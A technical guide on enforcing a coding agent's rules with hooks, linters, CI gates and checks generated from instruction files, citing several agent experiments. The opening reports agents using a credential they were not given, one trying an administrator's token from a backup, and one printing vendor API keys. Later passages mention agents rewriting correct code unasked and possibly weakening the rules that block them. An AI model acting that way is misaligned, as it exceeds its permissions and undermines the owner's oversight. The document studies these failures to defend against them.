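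One result suggests that a written rule can help. OpenCode found a powerful token and used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file for this temptation told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task. The token never reached the service in the five runs with that file, but in one of them the agent tried an administrator's token from a backup file and the gate stopped it. Five runs per condition is a very small sample, but the results are consistent with the advice to remove stray credentials rather than only forbid their use.

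Dhuri made the same mistake in the test setup, leaving API keys for four AI vendors where every agent's commands could read them. One OpenCode run printed all four keys, but no agent used another vendor's key.

The other half of the experiment, which also included Gemini CLI, measured ordinary programming on small projects, using tests that the agents couldn't read. Codex passed 99.0% of these tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

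Codex lost those points by following the file. One line required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry. This key is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. Another line told the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex required the key for operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, so the hidden tests, which never sent one, failed. Codex's choice was reasonable, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement.

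Dhuri, who wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, hadn't planned the clash and concedes that the line was badly written. The loss came from 6 of 12 small projects, each run once. The result shows that one agent can interpret a sentence much more strictly than three others, but not how much an instruction file typically worsens results.

Dhuri also switched off every agent's permission prompts, and for Codex the same option removed the sandbox. This isolated the effect of the file, but the experiment therefore didn't test what the vendors' own controls would have stopped. Dhuri recommends leaving the prompts on and putting a gate in front of risky services.

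### Planting violations to test a block

Dhuri found the script error on November 12, eighteen days after the run ended, by reading the gate's logs. Before the run, Dhuri had noted on three different days that the script matched the plan. A developer who checks a hook by rereading its configuration could make the same mistake. Deliberately attempting a violation to see whether the hook blocks it is a safer test.

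The owner can test the script alone by sending it a made-up tool call and printing the exit code:

```sh
echo '{"tool_input":{"command":"npm install nanoid"}}' \
  | node .claude/hooks/use-pnpm.cjs; echo $?
```

The result should be 2. It should be 0 for "pnpm add nanoid" and for a search of the documentation for "npm". These cases run in seconds and can stay in the project as ordinary tests, along with any command the hook has wrongly blocked.

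That doesn't show whether the harness ever starts the script. To find out, the owner can ask the agent in a real session to run "npm --version", which breaks the rule but does no harm if it gets through. The request should be explicit, and it may help to remove the written rule from the instruction file for the test. Otherwise the agent may use pnpm, leaving the hook nothing to block. Waiting for a natural violation could take a long time, since Dhuri's agents tried something forbidden in only 5 of 90 gated runs. If the shop also has a deny rule, the owner should check that the refusal contains the hook's own message, because either one could stop the command.

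The next test is to break the hook on purpose. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run the harmless command "ls" while the script's file is missing. With onFailure set to "block", Claude Code refuses the command and names the setting in the error. Without that setting, the command runs and lists the files. The owner can also test whether other failures have the intended result by making the script exit with code 1 or run past a short timeout.

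Each test needs repeating wherever people use the agent, including Windows machines and cloud sessions, and again after an update. The result should come from the terminal, the database or a log, since the agent's summary can be wrong.

A deletion planted to test a block must be harmless even if the block fails. In PostgreSQL, the owner can connect with the agent's account and run "DELETE FROM orders WHERE false". The condition matches no rows, but PostgreSQL still checks whether the account has the right to delete. A correctly limited account gets a "permission denied" error. If PostgreSQL reports that it deleted zero rows, the account has a right to delete that it shouldn't have.

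## Checking the work before it is accepted

A check on the shop's import rule can run after the agent has written the code. Developers already have several kinds of tools for reviewing each other's code, and the same tools work on an agent's code.

### What each tool can decide

A **formatter** rewrites the layout of code, such as its indentation and line breaks, without changing what the code does. It fixes layout mistakes instead of just reporting them, so nobody has to point them out to the agent.

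A **linter** usually parses the source into a syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts. For example, a function contains a statement, which contains a call, which has arguments. A text search for "eval(" also matches comments, whereas a linter can match only real calls. But the tree doesn't show what a variable will hold. If a line logs a field called "note", the linter can't detect that customers type their phone numbers into it.

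A **type checker** works out what kind of value each expression can have and rejects combinations that don't fit. TypeScript adds one to JavaScript. If the shop's logging function accepts only an event name from a fixed list and an order number, passing it a customer's email address is a type error, so the checker enforces the stricter version of the logging rule without running the program. But if the code declares both order numbers and email addresses as plain text, the checker will accept either, so the owner has to give order numbers their own type.

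An **import-graph rule** checks which files import which others across the whole project, so it can find indirect routes, such as a page importing a date helper that in turn imports the database. The shop's pages are meant to reach the database through the intermediate layer, so the rule has to ban only the routes that bypass that layer.

A **test** runs the code, so it can examine actual values. For the logging rule, a test can place an order under an unusual invented name and then search the log for that name. A test covers only the cases it runs, so this one would miss the phone number in the note unless it also filled in the note.

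None of these tools comes with a project's own rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a rule specific to the project, for example by making a data-layer module import a web route. Nine free tools on their default or standard settings found 8 of the 31. The Rust compiler and linter found six of those, two of them because the project's settings already banned the code.

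A commercial checker made by Wynter's company found all 31 defects, at least in part. The study team had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the defects broke. The comparison therefore shows that someone has to give a tool the rules, and several of the free tools accept custom ones.

### An import boundary for the shop

Suppose the agent is building a page that lists a customer's gift cards and writes the file src/ui/gift-card-page.js:

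```js
import { db } from "../db/client.js";
import { cardList } from "./card-list.js";

export async function giftCardPage(customerId) {
  const result = await db.query(
    "SELECT code, balance FROM gift_cards WHERE customer_id = $1",
    [customerId]
  );
  return cardList(result.rows);
}
```

The page works, and a test of what it displays would pass. ESLint, a widely used linter for JavaScript, has a built-in rule that restricts imports. The shop can apply it to the interface folder:

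```js
export default [
  {
    files: ["src/ui/**/*.js"],
    rules: {
      "no-restricted-imports": ["error", {
        patterns: [{
          group: ["**/db", "**/db/**"],
          message:
            "Interface code must not import database code. " +
            "Call a function in src/services, and add one there if none fits."
        }]
      }]
    }
  }
];
```

The patterns match any import path that goes through a folder called "db". When ESLint checks the page, it prints:

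```
src/ui/gift-card-page.js
  1:1  error  '../db/client.js' import is restricted from being used
  by a pattern. Interface code must not import database code. Call a
  function in src/services, and add one there if none fits
  no-restricted-imports
```

With a hook that runs after each edit, the agent gets this message while it is still working on the page:

1. The agent writes the file.
2. The harness starts the hook, which runs ESLint on that file.
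3. ESLint finds the import, and the harness adds the message to the model's context.
4. The model requests two more edits, one to create a function in the services folder and one to make the page call it.
5. The hook runs again after each edit, finds nothing and adds nothing.

The query moves to src/services/gift-cards.js, which may import the database:

```js
import { db } from "../db/client.js";

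export async function giftCardsFor(customerId) {
  const result = await db.query(
    "SELECT code, balance FROM gift_cards WHERE customer_id = $1",
    [customerId]
  );
  return result.rows;
}
```

The corrected page is shorter than before:

```js
import { giftCardsFor } from "../services/gift-cards.js";
import { cardList } from "./card-list.js";

export async function giftCardPage(customerId) {
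  return cardList(await giftCardsFor(customerId));
}
```

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A hook that only runs ESLint would not pass the report to the model, because when ESLint finds a violation, it prints its report to standard output and exits with code 1. Like the npm hook, the script has to write the message to standard error and exit with code 2.

The rule checks only ordinary import statements in files ending in ".js", so it misses pages written in TypeScript, modules loaded at runtime, and the indirect import through a date helper. An import-graph tool would catch the indirect import.

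### The message as an instruction

The last two sentences of the shop's error message could have come from CLAUDE.md, but the agent reads them just after breaking the rule, with the file and line attached. It doesn't have to recognize that the rule applies, because a deterministic check has already established that. In the experiment on wording, agents seemed to fail at recognizing when the rule applied.

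If a message only reports a restricted import, the agent has to decide how to fix it and might, for example, copy the database code into the interface folder. The shop's message rules that out by specifying where the query belongs.

Wynter's main experiment tested how well agents act on such messages. Claude Code worked on 25 of the defective pull requests with three models, five times with each. In one condition, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received the checker's findings, which gave each violation's location and the goal of the repair but no finished patch. The table shows how many runs ended with every defect repaired, before Wynter tested whether the code compiled:

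| Kind of defect | Haiku 4.5, alone / with findings | Sonnet 5.5, alone / with findings | Fable 5.1, alone / with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from the code alone | 15 / 11 of 15 | 15 / 15 of 15 | 14 / 15 of 15 |
| Project convention | 11 / 38 of 40 | 20 / 40 of 40 | 21 / 40 of 40 |
| Architecture rule | 5 / 35 of 45 | 19 / 41 of 45 | 13 / 45 of 45 |
| Several defects | 4 / 23 of 25 | 5 / 22 of 25 | 8 / 25 of 25 |

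Haiku made a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 26% of all runs without findings and 69% with them. Sonnet's rate rose from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%. The agents had little trouble with defects plainly visible in the code and failed mostly on rules they had to discover. Once they had a finding that located the defect, they could usually repair it.

These results don't show that an error message works better than the same sentence in an instruction file. Only four of the ten projects had such a file, so the agents working alone often had to guess the rules. The two conditions also used different instructions, and agents that received findings could try again. The study of contribution rules comes closer to the right comparison. In that study, sending a message afterwards worked far better for required checks than quoting the clause beforehand.

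Haiku's drop from 15 to 11 on visible defects came from a single pull request, where a change to a shared function had broken four calls. The checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired the defect every time when working alone. The checker's message should therefore list every location it can, or state that there may be others.

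### OpenAI's custom linters

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that relies heavily on error messages to guide its coding agents. Over five months, Codex agents wrote all of an internal product of about a million lines of code. Custom linters and structural tests enforce a fixed order of layers within each part of the business logic and reject any dependency the team hasn't allowed. Other linters check logging, naming and file size. The team includes repair instructions in the error messages so that they enter the agent's context. When documenting a rule isn't enough, the team enforces it in code.

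This is OpenAI's account of its own product. It includes no comparison with a project without the linters, and no figures on how often the linters rejected a change or how often the agent then fixed it properly. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, points out that the team used model-based agents as well as linters to monitor the architecture. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much each contributed to the result.

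Codex also wrote the linters, which is a reason for caution. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks of writing a checker for a known security flaw, each with a vulnerable version of the code and a fixed one. They concluded that writing reliable, reusable checkers is still difficult for current agents. An import rule is much simpler to check than most security flaws, but the shop can use the same method by keeping the two versions of the gift-card page as test files and confirming that the rule rejects one and accepts the other.

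### Experiments on feedback during the work

Researchers put linters inside the agent loop well before coding agents had hooks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an editing command with a built-in linter. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the command discarded the edit and showed the agent the error. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of 300 real programming tasks, compared with 15.0% when the command accepted every edit. The difference is nine tasks, and results on individual tasks varied considerably between runs, so it could be due to chance. The linter also caught only errors of form, not breaches of a project's rules.

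A year later, Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, separated two kinds of feedback at Meta. Their agent, built on Llama models, tried to repair the code behind 123 real test failures in 15 programming languages:

| Feedback after an edit | Solved in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
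| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

Static analysis means examining code without running it, and includes linting. It added 7 solved tasks, and test results added 19. The advantage of tests isn't surprising, since the agent saw the results of the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded. Tests alone and the two combined differed by only two tasks.

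Passing the checks didn't guarantee that engineers would accept a patch. When Meta used the agent on live test failures for three months, every patch sent to an engineer had passed static analysis, the tests and a review by another model. Engineers reviewed 80% of the patches and merged 31.5% of those.

Broken code can also pass when a linter is the only check. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites evidence that studies that judge code only with a scanner overstate security by 7 to 21 times, and that 37% to 60% of the programs they count as secure don't work. The review found that code stayed correct mainly when repairs also had to pass tests or a similar check. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) used such a check. It fed findings from two Python tools, Bandit and Pylint, back to the model and accepted only repairs that improved the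 code. In the best cases, insecure code fell by 32% and correctness rose by 11%.

### Ruling out type errors as the model writes

All of these loops catch mistakes after the model has made them. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that prevents some mistakes during generation. A model writes code one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. The method accepts a token only if the program so far, including that token, could still be completed as a well-typed program. Otherwise, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws another.

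An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it needs a complete program. Suppose the model has written "parseInt(num", where "num" is a number but the function needs text. The method searches for operations that turn a number into text, so it accepts ".toString()" and rejects a comma, which would leave "num" as a number.

The group tested six open-weight models on short TypeScript tasks. When the models wrote functions from scratch, the number of programs that failed to compile fell by 74.8% on one benchmark and 56.0% on the other. Preventing every syntax error would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8% of those failures. The number of correct solutions rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because a program can have valid types and still compute the wrong answer.

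The results may slightly overstate the method's benefit. Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile, and some of those might have compiled on a second attempt without it. Generation with the constraint took 39% to 52% longer. Some programs also never finished because the model, after being steered away from its first choice, kept adding to the same expression until time ran out.

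Developers can't add this to Claude Code or Codex themselves because it needs next-token probabilities, and commercial services returned only the chosen tokens when the group wrote its paper. A vendor could build it in, and some already use a similar method to guarantee valid JSON. For now, the shop has to check types after the agent has written the code.

### Where to run each check

The same linter can run at four points, which differ in what they cost and what they guarantee:

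| Where | Suitable checks | Time | Noise | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each edit | Formatter, linter on one file | Seconds, at every edit | High while code is unfinished | Misses some edits |
| When the agent tries to stop | Type checker, import graph, related tests | Up to a few minutes per attempt | Lower, though the agent may only be asking a question | The agent can eventually stop anyway |
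| At commit | Fast checks on the proposed change | Seconds, or people start skipping it | Low | Anyone can skip it |
| In CI | Everything, including the full test suite | Minutes or more | Low, apart from unreliable tests | Can cover every change |

A check that runs after each edit often runs on unfinished code. An agent may add an import in one edit and the code that uses it in the next. A linter that automatically removes unused imports would delete the import before the second edit, which would then fail. Only rules that hold even for unfinished code, such as the shop's import boundary, belong in these checks.

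Claude Code also runs all matching hooks in parallel. If the formatter and the linter are separate hooks, the linter may read a file while the formatter is rewriting it. Putting both commands in one script, with the formatter first, avoids this. To catch files that the agent changes through the shell, Anthropic suggests also running the hook after shell commands and having it use Git to list the changed files.

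A hook that checks the agent's work at the end isn't binding. If the hook sends the agent back eight times in a row without progress, Claude Code overrides it, although a developer can raise that limit. Anthropic's sample script lets the agent stop if the hook has already sent it back once, so the agent can finish with failing tests on its second attempt. The hook doesn't run if the session ends with an error from the model's server.

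Git doesn't copy pre-commit scripts when someone downloads a repository, so a new colleague doesn't have them until they are installed separately. The option "--no-verify" also skips them. Even when the scripts run, a linter that reads a file on disk can check a different version from the one Git records if the agent edits the file after staging it for the commit.

### The binding copy belongs on the server

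The CI result should determine whether a change can be merged, because CI still catches the forbidden import when a hook or pre-commit script on the agent's machine didn't run. Many services let a team mark a check as required, and without that setting a change that fails the check can still be merged. The owner should also have to approve changes to the linter's configuration, since the agent could otherwise submit a forbidden import together with a weaker rule.

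The local copies are still worth having because they are faster. An agent that learns about the import seconds after writing it has one file to repair, but by the time CI reports it, the agent may have built three more pages the same way. All the copies should run the same command with the same version of the linter, or the agent will satisfy one and fail another.

By contrast, Lopopolo reports that few checks can block a merge in the OpenAI team's repository, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce so many changes. He adds that this would be irresponsible in a project with less throughput. The argument is strongest for slow or unreliable tests. It hardly applies to the shop's import rule, which takes seconds to check and gives the same result every time.

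### Loops that don't end and suites that take too long

An agent can keep failing a check without getting any closer to passing it. In the SWE-agent experiments, Yang and colleagues found that attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. Part of that drop occurs because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place, but a tenth repair attempt is still rarely worth the money.

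The usual remedy is to limit the number of attempts. *LLMLOOP* (2026), a system that repairs generated code in stages, has the model fix compilation errors first, then test failures, then the findings of a static analyzer, and moves on when a stage succeeds or reaches its limit. If the shop's agent reaches its limit, it should report which check still fails and leave the change unmerged. Two rules that no code can satisfy together will also cause an endless loop, which more attempts won't fix.

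A repair can break something else, so the other checks have to run again. Wynter's agents had no compiler, and 50 of the 851 repairs that Wynter later examined didn't compile, all of them in Rust or C++. Feeding compiler errors back to the agents might have fixed some of them.

In Wynter's experiment, the extra work also raised the cost of a change, including the charge for the checker, to about two to three times the cost without findings. Even so, Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many runs as the larger Fable did alone, at about a fifth of the price.

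Tests can take far longer than a linter. If the shop's full suite takes ten minutes and the agent makes thirty edits, running the suite after each one would take five hours. Running it only when the agent tries to stop would take half an hour, with two rounds of repairs. A suite that needs eleven minutes would exceed Claude Code's default time limit for hooks, and the agent could then stop without a test result. It is better to run only the tests related to the changed files before the agent stops, and the rest in CI. The hook should also shorten the output, because test failures can fill much of the model's context, as Maddila and colleagues note.

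Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes fail even though the code hasn't changed. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, about 18% of full runs will include at least one such failure (1 − 0.999^200). The agent may then try to fix code that works. OpenAI's team often reruns such tests, but this can let real bugs through. If a bug makes a test fail half the time and the team allows one rerun, the bug will get through 75% of the time.

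### Adding a check to code that already breaks the rule

Suppose the shop's interface already contains forty direct imports of database code when the owner turns on the new rule. CI would reject every change, even those unrelated to the database. After each edit, the agent would also see old violations in whatever file it had opened, and it would probably try to fix them. An agent asked to add gift cards could end up rewriting a dozen pages. When Wynter asked agents to review five correct pull requests and fix any problems, they changed or deleted code in 66 of 75 runs.

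The owner can avoid this by accepting the old violations for now and rejecting only new ones:

1. Run the check on the whole project without blocking anything, and read the results. If some of the forty imports are legitimate, correct the rule first.
2. Record the remaining violations in a baseline, a file that lists what the check should ignore. ESLint can create one with the option "--suppress-rule".
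3. Make the check required in CI, using the baseline.
4. Remove the old violations in separate changes, and shrink the baseline each time.

ESLint's baseline stores the number of violations of each rule in each file. If the agent replaces one forbidden import in a file with another, the number stays the same and the check passes. A baseline that lists the imported modules by name would catch the swap. Identifying violations by line number works badly because adding a line at the top of a file moves every violation below it.

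Another approach is to check only the lines a change touches. This needs no baseline, but it treats an old import as new when someone moves it to another file. It can also miss an indirect route that a change creates through a file the change doesn't touch.

An agent can do much of the cleanup. OpenAI's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up after their agents. According to Lopopolo, background Codex tasks now look for departures from the team's rules and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. In the shop, each repair would move one query into the services folder and lower the count in the baseline. Once no violations remain, the owner can delete the baseline, and the rule applies to every file.

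## Turning an existing instruction file into checks

The shop's five rules fit on one screen, but most real instruction files are longer and mix rules with background about the project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of public repositories, found a median length of 818 words, and a tenth of the projects had more than 3,010. Several research groups have built systems that use language models to translate such text into checks. Their results are also useful to a developer converting a file by hand, because they show which decisions the translation requires and where it goes wrong.

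### From a heading to a running check

In *ContextCov*, Reshabh Sharma describes a system that converts an instruction file in six steps:

1. **Parse the headings.** The system turns the file into a tree, so each rule keeps the headings above it. If "Use pytest" stands under "Backend" and "Testing", it won't become a rule for the frontend.
2. **Rewrite the rule.** A language model turns each line into a statement that makes sense without its surroundings. Here it produces "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests."
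3. **Route it.** The model assigns the statement to one of four classes: commands, code patterns, architecture rules that code can compute, and architecture rules that need judgment.
4. **Generate the check.** Claude Code writes a Python function for the first three classes and a list of review criteria for the fourth.
5. **Test it.** Claude Code tries the function on samples from the repository and revises it if the results look like false alarms. The system then confirms that the code parses and runs.
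6. **Run it** while the agent works, in a form that depends on the class.

The second step has already changed the rule, because "Use pytest" didn't mention integration tests, and a team might run those with another tool. The fifth step probably won't catch this, because Claude Code tests its function against the rewritten statement. A developer can catch it, since the system saves the original line, the rewritten statement and the code in a file that people can review and edit. The system also gives each rule an identifier computed from its headings and text, so editing one section of the instruction file regenerates only that section's checks.

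Sharma illustrates the four classes with the instruction file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

| What the file says | Form of the check | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Never compile with "npm run compile" | Command wrapper | The agent runs that command |
| Use parentheses around arrow-function parameters only when necessary | Syntax query | New code contains "(event) =>" instead of "event =>" |
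| The workbench folder has four listed subfolders | Dependency-graph rule | The agent creates a file outside those four |
| Don't use another component's storage keys | Warning from a model | Settings code seems to read a key that belongs to the terminal |

These cases aren't benchmark results. Sharma wrote them after reading the file and asking an agent how it would handle such tasks.

The command wrapper is a small script, also named "npm", in a folder that the system makes the shell search first when it looks for programs. Anything that runs "npm" therefore starts the wrapper, which either prints the rule and exits with an error or passes the command on to the real npm. Unlike the shop's hook, the wrapper catches an npm command inside a script, but it misses a command that gives the full path to the real program.

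The syntax query is effectively a linter rule. ESLint already has one for these parentheses, `arrow-parens`, so a developer converting the file by hand wouldn't need to generate a check.

The folder check has a worse problem. VS Code's instruction file describes four subfolders of the workbench: browser, services, contrib and api. The generated check rejects files anywhere else in the workbench, although Sharma's own example mentions existing code in a fifth subfolder, "common". This turns the file's description of the layout into a ban that would block legitimate work.

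### What "Use pnpm" leaves open

A colleague who reads "Use pnpm" fills in the details without noticing. Code has to give an answer for every command, including ones the author never considered. The shop's version, "Use pnpm, never npm", is more explicit, but it still leaves several questions open:

| Command | Question for the owner | What the shop's hook does now |
|---|---|---|
| yarn add nanoid | Does the rule forbid other package managers? | Allows it |
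| npx eslint src | Does it cover npx, which comes with npm? | Allows it |
| npm view nanoid | Does it forbid npm commands that install nothing? | Refuses it |
| cd tools/labels && npm ci | Does it apply in a folder that still keeps npm's own version record? | Refuses it |

Nobody chose the answers in the last column. They follow from the way the script compares the first word of each command with "npm".

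When an instruction is ambiguous, ContextCov takes the strictest reading. It turns "Use pnpm" into a block on npm, yarn and bun in every folder. Sharma calls this "failing closed", though the term usually describes what a system does when a check breaks, and ContextCov makes this choice when it writes the check. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false block by clarifying the instruction or adding an exception, whereas a missed violation stays in the code unnoticed.

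That is reasonable if someone is available to make the correction. An agent working alone overnight would run into the refusal in the labels folder and might spend hours trying to get around it. Sharma suggests the agent could propose a fix to the instruction file when a rule's scope seems wrong. The owner would have to approve each fix, because otherwise the agent could remove the rules that get in its way.

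*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports from field testing that strict checks can also lead people to turn protection off altogether. Its results show how this could happen. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into checks, then replayed recorded runs through them. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, 89 runs tried to write to a record, and the checks would have blocked all 89. Mondl and colleagues count this in the checks' favor, and the blocks may well be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before every write. But they measured how much of the policy the checks enforced, not whether the agent could still complete tasks that require writing to a record.

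*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice. The system turns corrections that a user types in the chat into lasting rules. If a rule's meaning remains unclear, the system neither shows it to the agent nor checks compliance with it. This avoids false blocks, but the user may believe that a rule is in force when it isn't.

For a small team, neither default makes much sense. The shop's owner can answer the four questions about pnpm in a minute.

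### ContextCov on 300 programming tasks

Sharma evaluated ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a patch fixes each bug. The tasks predate instruction files, so Sharma had a language model write an AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guides, linter settings and CI configuration. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks: 296 on commands, 241 on code patterns, 158 on architecture, and 93 lists of criteria for a model to judge.

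The checks reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. People reviewed a random sample of 384 reports and agreed with 82.81%, so about 66 were wrong. At that rate, more than 900 of the 5,435 would be false. The agreement rate covers only reports about code, so it leaves out the 296 checks on commands, the largest class. It doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. It also doesn't measure the share of checks that are correct, because one faulty check can produce hundreds of reports.

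The main experiment compared three ways of giving the rules to an agent, OpenCode running GPT-5.2:

| What the agent received | Patches with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The file, plus comments from a model reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The file, plus reports from ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The comparison favored ContextCov, so the gap between 67.0% and 88.3% is weaker evidence for converting rules into checks than it looks. ContextCov's checks identified what the agent had to fix, and the same checks then scored the result. The agent had up to five rounds to correct its patch, while the agent with only the file had none. The result shows that an agent can usually satisfy a check that reports its mistakes, but not how much better the agent followed the rules themselves, since some of the checks encoded them incorrectly.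 Dhuri repeats the two percentages without mentioning how Sharma scored them.

Claude Opus 4.5, the reviewer model, also judged the finished patches against the instruction files, and its results were almost the same with and without the checks. It passed 30.1% of the patches made with the checks and 29.2% of those made with the file alone, and averaged 1.15 complaints per patch in both groups. Sharma suggests that the reviewer's complaints are about things the checks don't cover. That may be true, but the only measure that improved is the one the agent was working to satisfy.

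The 50.3% for the model reviewer may be an error. The paper gives identical results for those patches whether the checks or the reviewer scored them: 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations. Two such different scoring methods could match by coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely. The figure shouldn't count as evidence that a model reviewer makes compliance worse.

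The result is also limited because the model wrote the files partly from linter and CI settings, so they probably contain more rules that code can check than developers' own files would.

The number of solved tasks is more independent, because each project's own tests decided it. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the file alone, and failed 9 that it had solved. If the checks made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). Sharma acknowledges making three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.017. The gain also came entirely from Django and SymPy, which supplied 191 of the 300 tasks. In the other ten projects combined, the agent solved one fewer task with the checks. In Pylint, which had the most checks, the agent solved three of six tasks with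 the file alone and none with the checks.

Extra attempts could explain some of the gain, although the agent with the model reviewer had just as many and solved no more tasks than the agent with the file alone. The safest conclusion is that the checks didn't noticeably reduce the agent's ability to fix bugs. They did increase its average time per task from 328 seconds to 422.

A fairer experiment would score the patches with checks that the agent never saw and give every agent the same number of attempts. Zhou and colleagues come closer to this in a small test with 29 hand-written scoring criteria. Averaged over six models, agents met 54.0% of the criteria when they received the relevant rules as text and 70.1% when they also received checks while working.

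In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 convert the contributor documentation of the same 12 projects into checks. The model extracted 1,759 rules, 989 of which concerned something a program could inspect. The group then removed recommendations and rules outside an agent's control, and the remaining 823 became checks. Two experienced developers reviewed 150 of the checks and accepted 87.2%.

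With a stronger model and a different method, about one check in eight was still wrong. Sharma's figure counts reports instead of checks, so the two aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that someone has to review every generated check before it can block anything.

### Settling the meaning first

Two other systems translate access rules, which state who may do what to which resource. The shop's rule on production data is an access rule.

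*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates written access rules into Rego, the language used by Open Policy Agent, a popular program for making access decisions. A language model splits the text into single rules and extracts the parts of each one, such as the person, the action and the resource. The system checks these parts against the organization's list of recognized names, then generates the code and tests it.

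Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy started with 485 statements. Their system accepted 389 as clear access rules, and 371 of those produced code that compiled. In tests of requests that a policy should refuse, 98.9% passed. However, the generated policies refuse everything they don't explicitly allow, so a policy that never allowed anything would pass these tests too. In tests of requests that a policy should allow, only 82.2% passed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mostly blame the generated tests for the failures, not the policies.

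The tests also come from the same extracted parts as the policy. If the model misreads who may do something, the policy and its test will contain the same mistake, and the test will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognize this risk and plan to generate the tests separately.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) tries to settle what the rules mean before a model writes the policy. In its example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members may download tracks, and "The producer may also download any track." The quoted sentence could give producers their own right to download, or it could require a band member to be the producer as well. The term "band members" must also be defined, because a policy that checks only for the role "band member" would let members of any band download the album.

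A model proposes a translation of each sentence into the policy language Cedar, and a person or another model approves it. If the text doesn't state whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks, which would have exposed the mistake about VS Code's folders.

The system uses the approved readings to compute a floor (the requests that the policy must allow) and a ceiling (the most it may allow). If a list of permitted cases is complete, the two are the same. The model then writes a policy, and a verifier either proves that it stays between these limits or returns a request that breaks one of them. Unlike a set of tests, the verifier covers every possible request.

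On 200 rules with a known correct policy, the system produced an equivalent policy for 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies were wrong even though each passed its own verification, because the approved target was wrong and a proof can't detect that. In 17 of those 19, the target required access that the correct policy denies. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so it's unclear how many of these mistakes a person would catch.

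### Converting a file by hand

**Inventory.** The owner starts by copying every rule into a list, along with the headings above it. A sentence that contains two rules needs two entries, so "Use pnpm, never npm" becomes a requirement and a ban. Descriptions of the project can stay where they are, because turning them into rules would repeat the mistake with the workbench folders. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 86.2% of instruction sets contain such descriptions.

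This is also the time to delete rules that no longer apply, because a check would enforce them even more reliably than a written instruction does. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices.

**Sort.** Where each entry goes depends on the damage a violation would do and on the answers to the four questions about whether code can check the rule. A built-in setting is worth looking for first, then a ready-made linter rule, and a script is worth writing only if neither exists. Settings are easy to misread, though. After labeling the rules in his sample, Yan found three mistakes in his own reference table of Claude Code's controls. He had listed one setting as restricting access to folders when it grants access. He had also overlooked that a list of allowed network domains blocks nothing unless the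 developer also turns on a stricter mode.

Before anyone writes code, each rule needs at least three examples: one that follows it, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. Dang and colleagues test every generated check this way. The third example is there because a check that finds nothing relevant should report that the rule didn't apply, not that it was followed. For the pnpm rule, the examples could be `pnpm add nanoid`, `npm install nanoid` and `git status`, followed by the four unclear commands with the owner's answers.

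The owner should choose these examples, because a model that has misread the rule may write examples that fit its mistake. An agent can then write the check. For simple patterns, Anthropic's *Hookify*, a plugin for Claude Code, can draft a rule from a plain sentence such as "Don't use console.log in TypeScript files", or suggest rules based on recent corrections in the conversation. The rules match text patterns in commands, file edits, prompts and the agent's attempts to stop working, and can warn or block. Because they only match text, they suit the npm rule better than the logging rule.

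The shop can test both checks on past work by running the import check on every change merged in the last few months and the npm check on commands from saved sessions. If the import check flags a change that a person approved, either the reviewer missed a violation or the check is stricter than the team's practice, and the owner has to read the change to find out which. A long list of flags usually means the rule needs rewording, not that the team has been careless.

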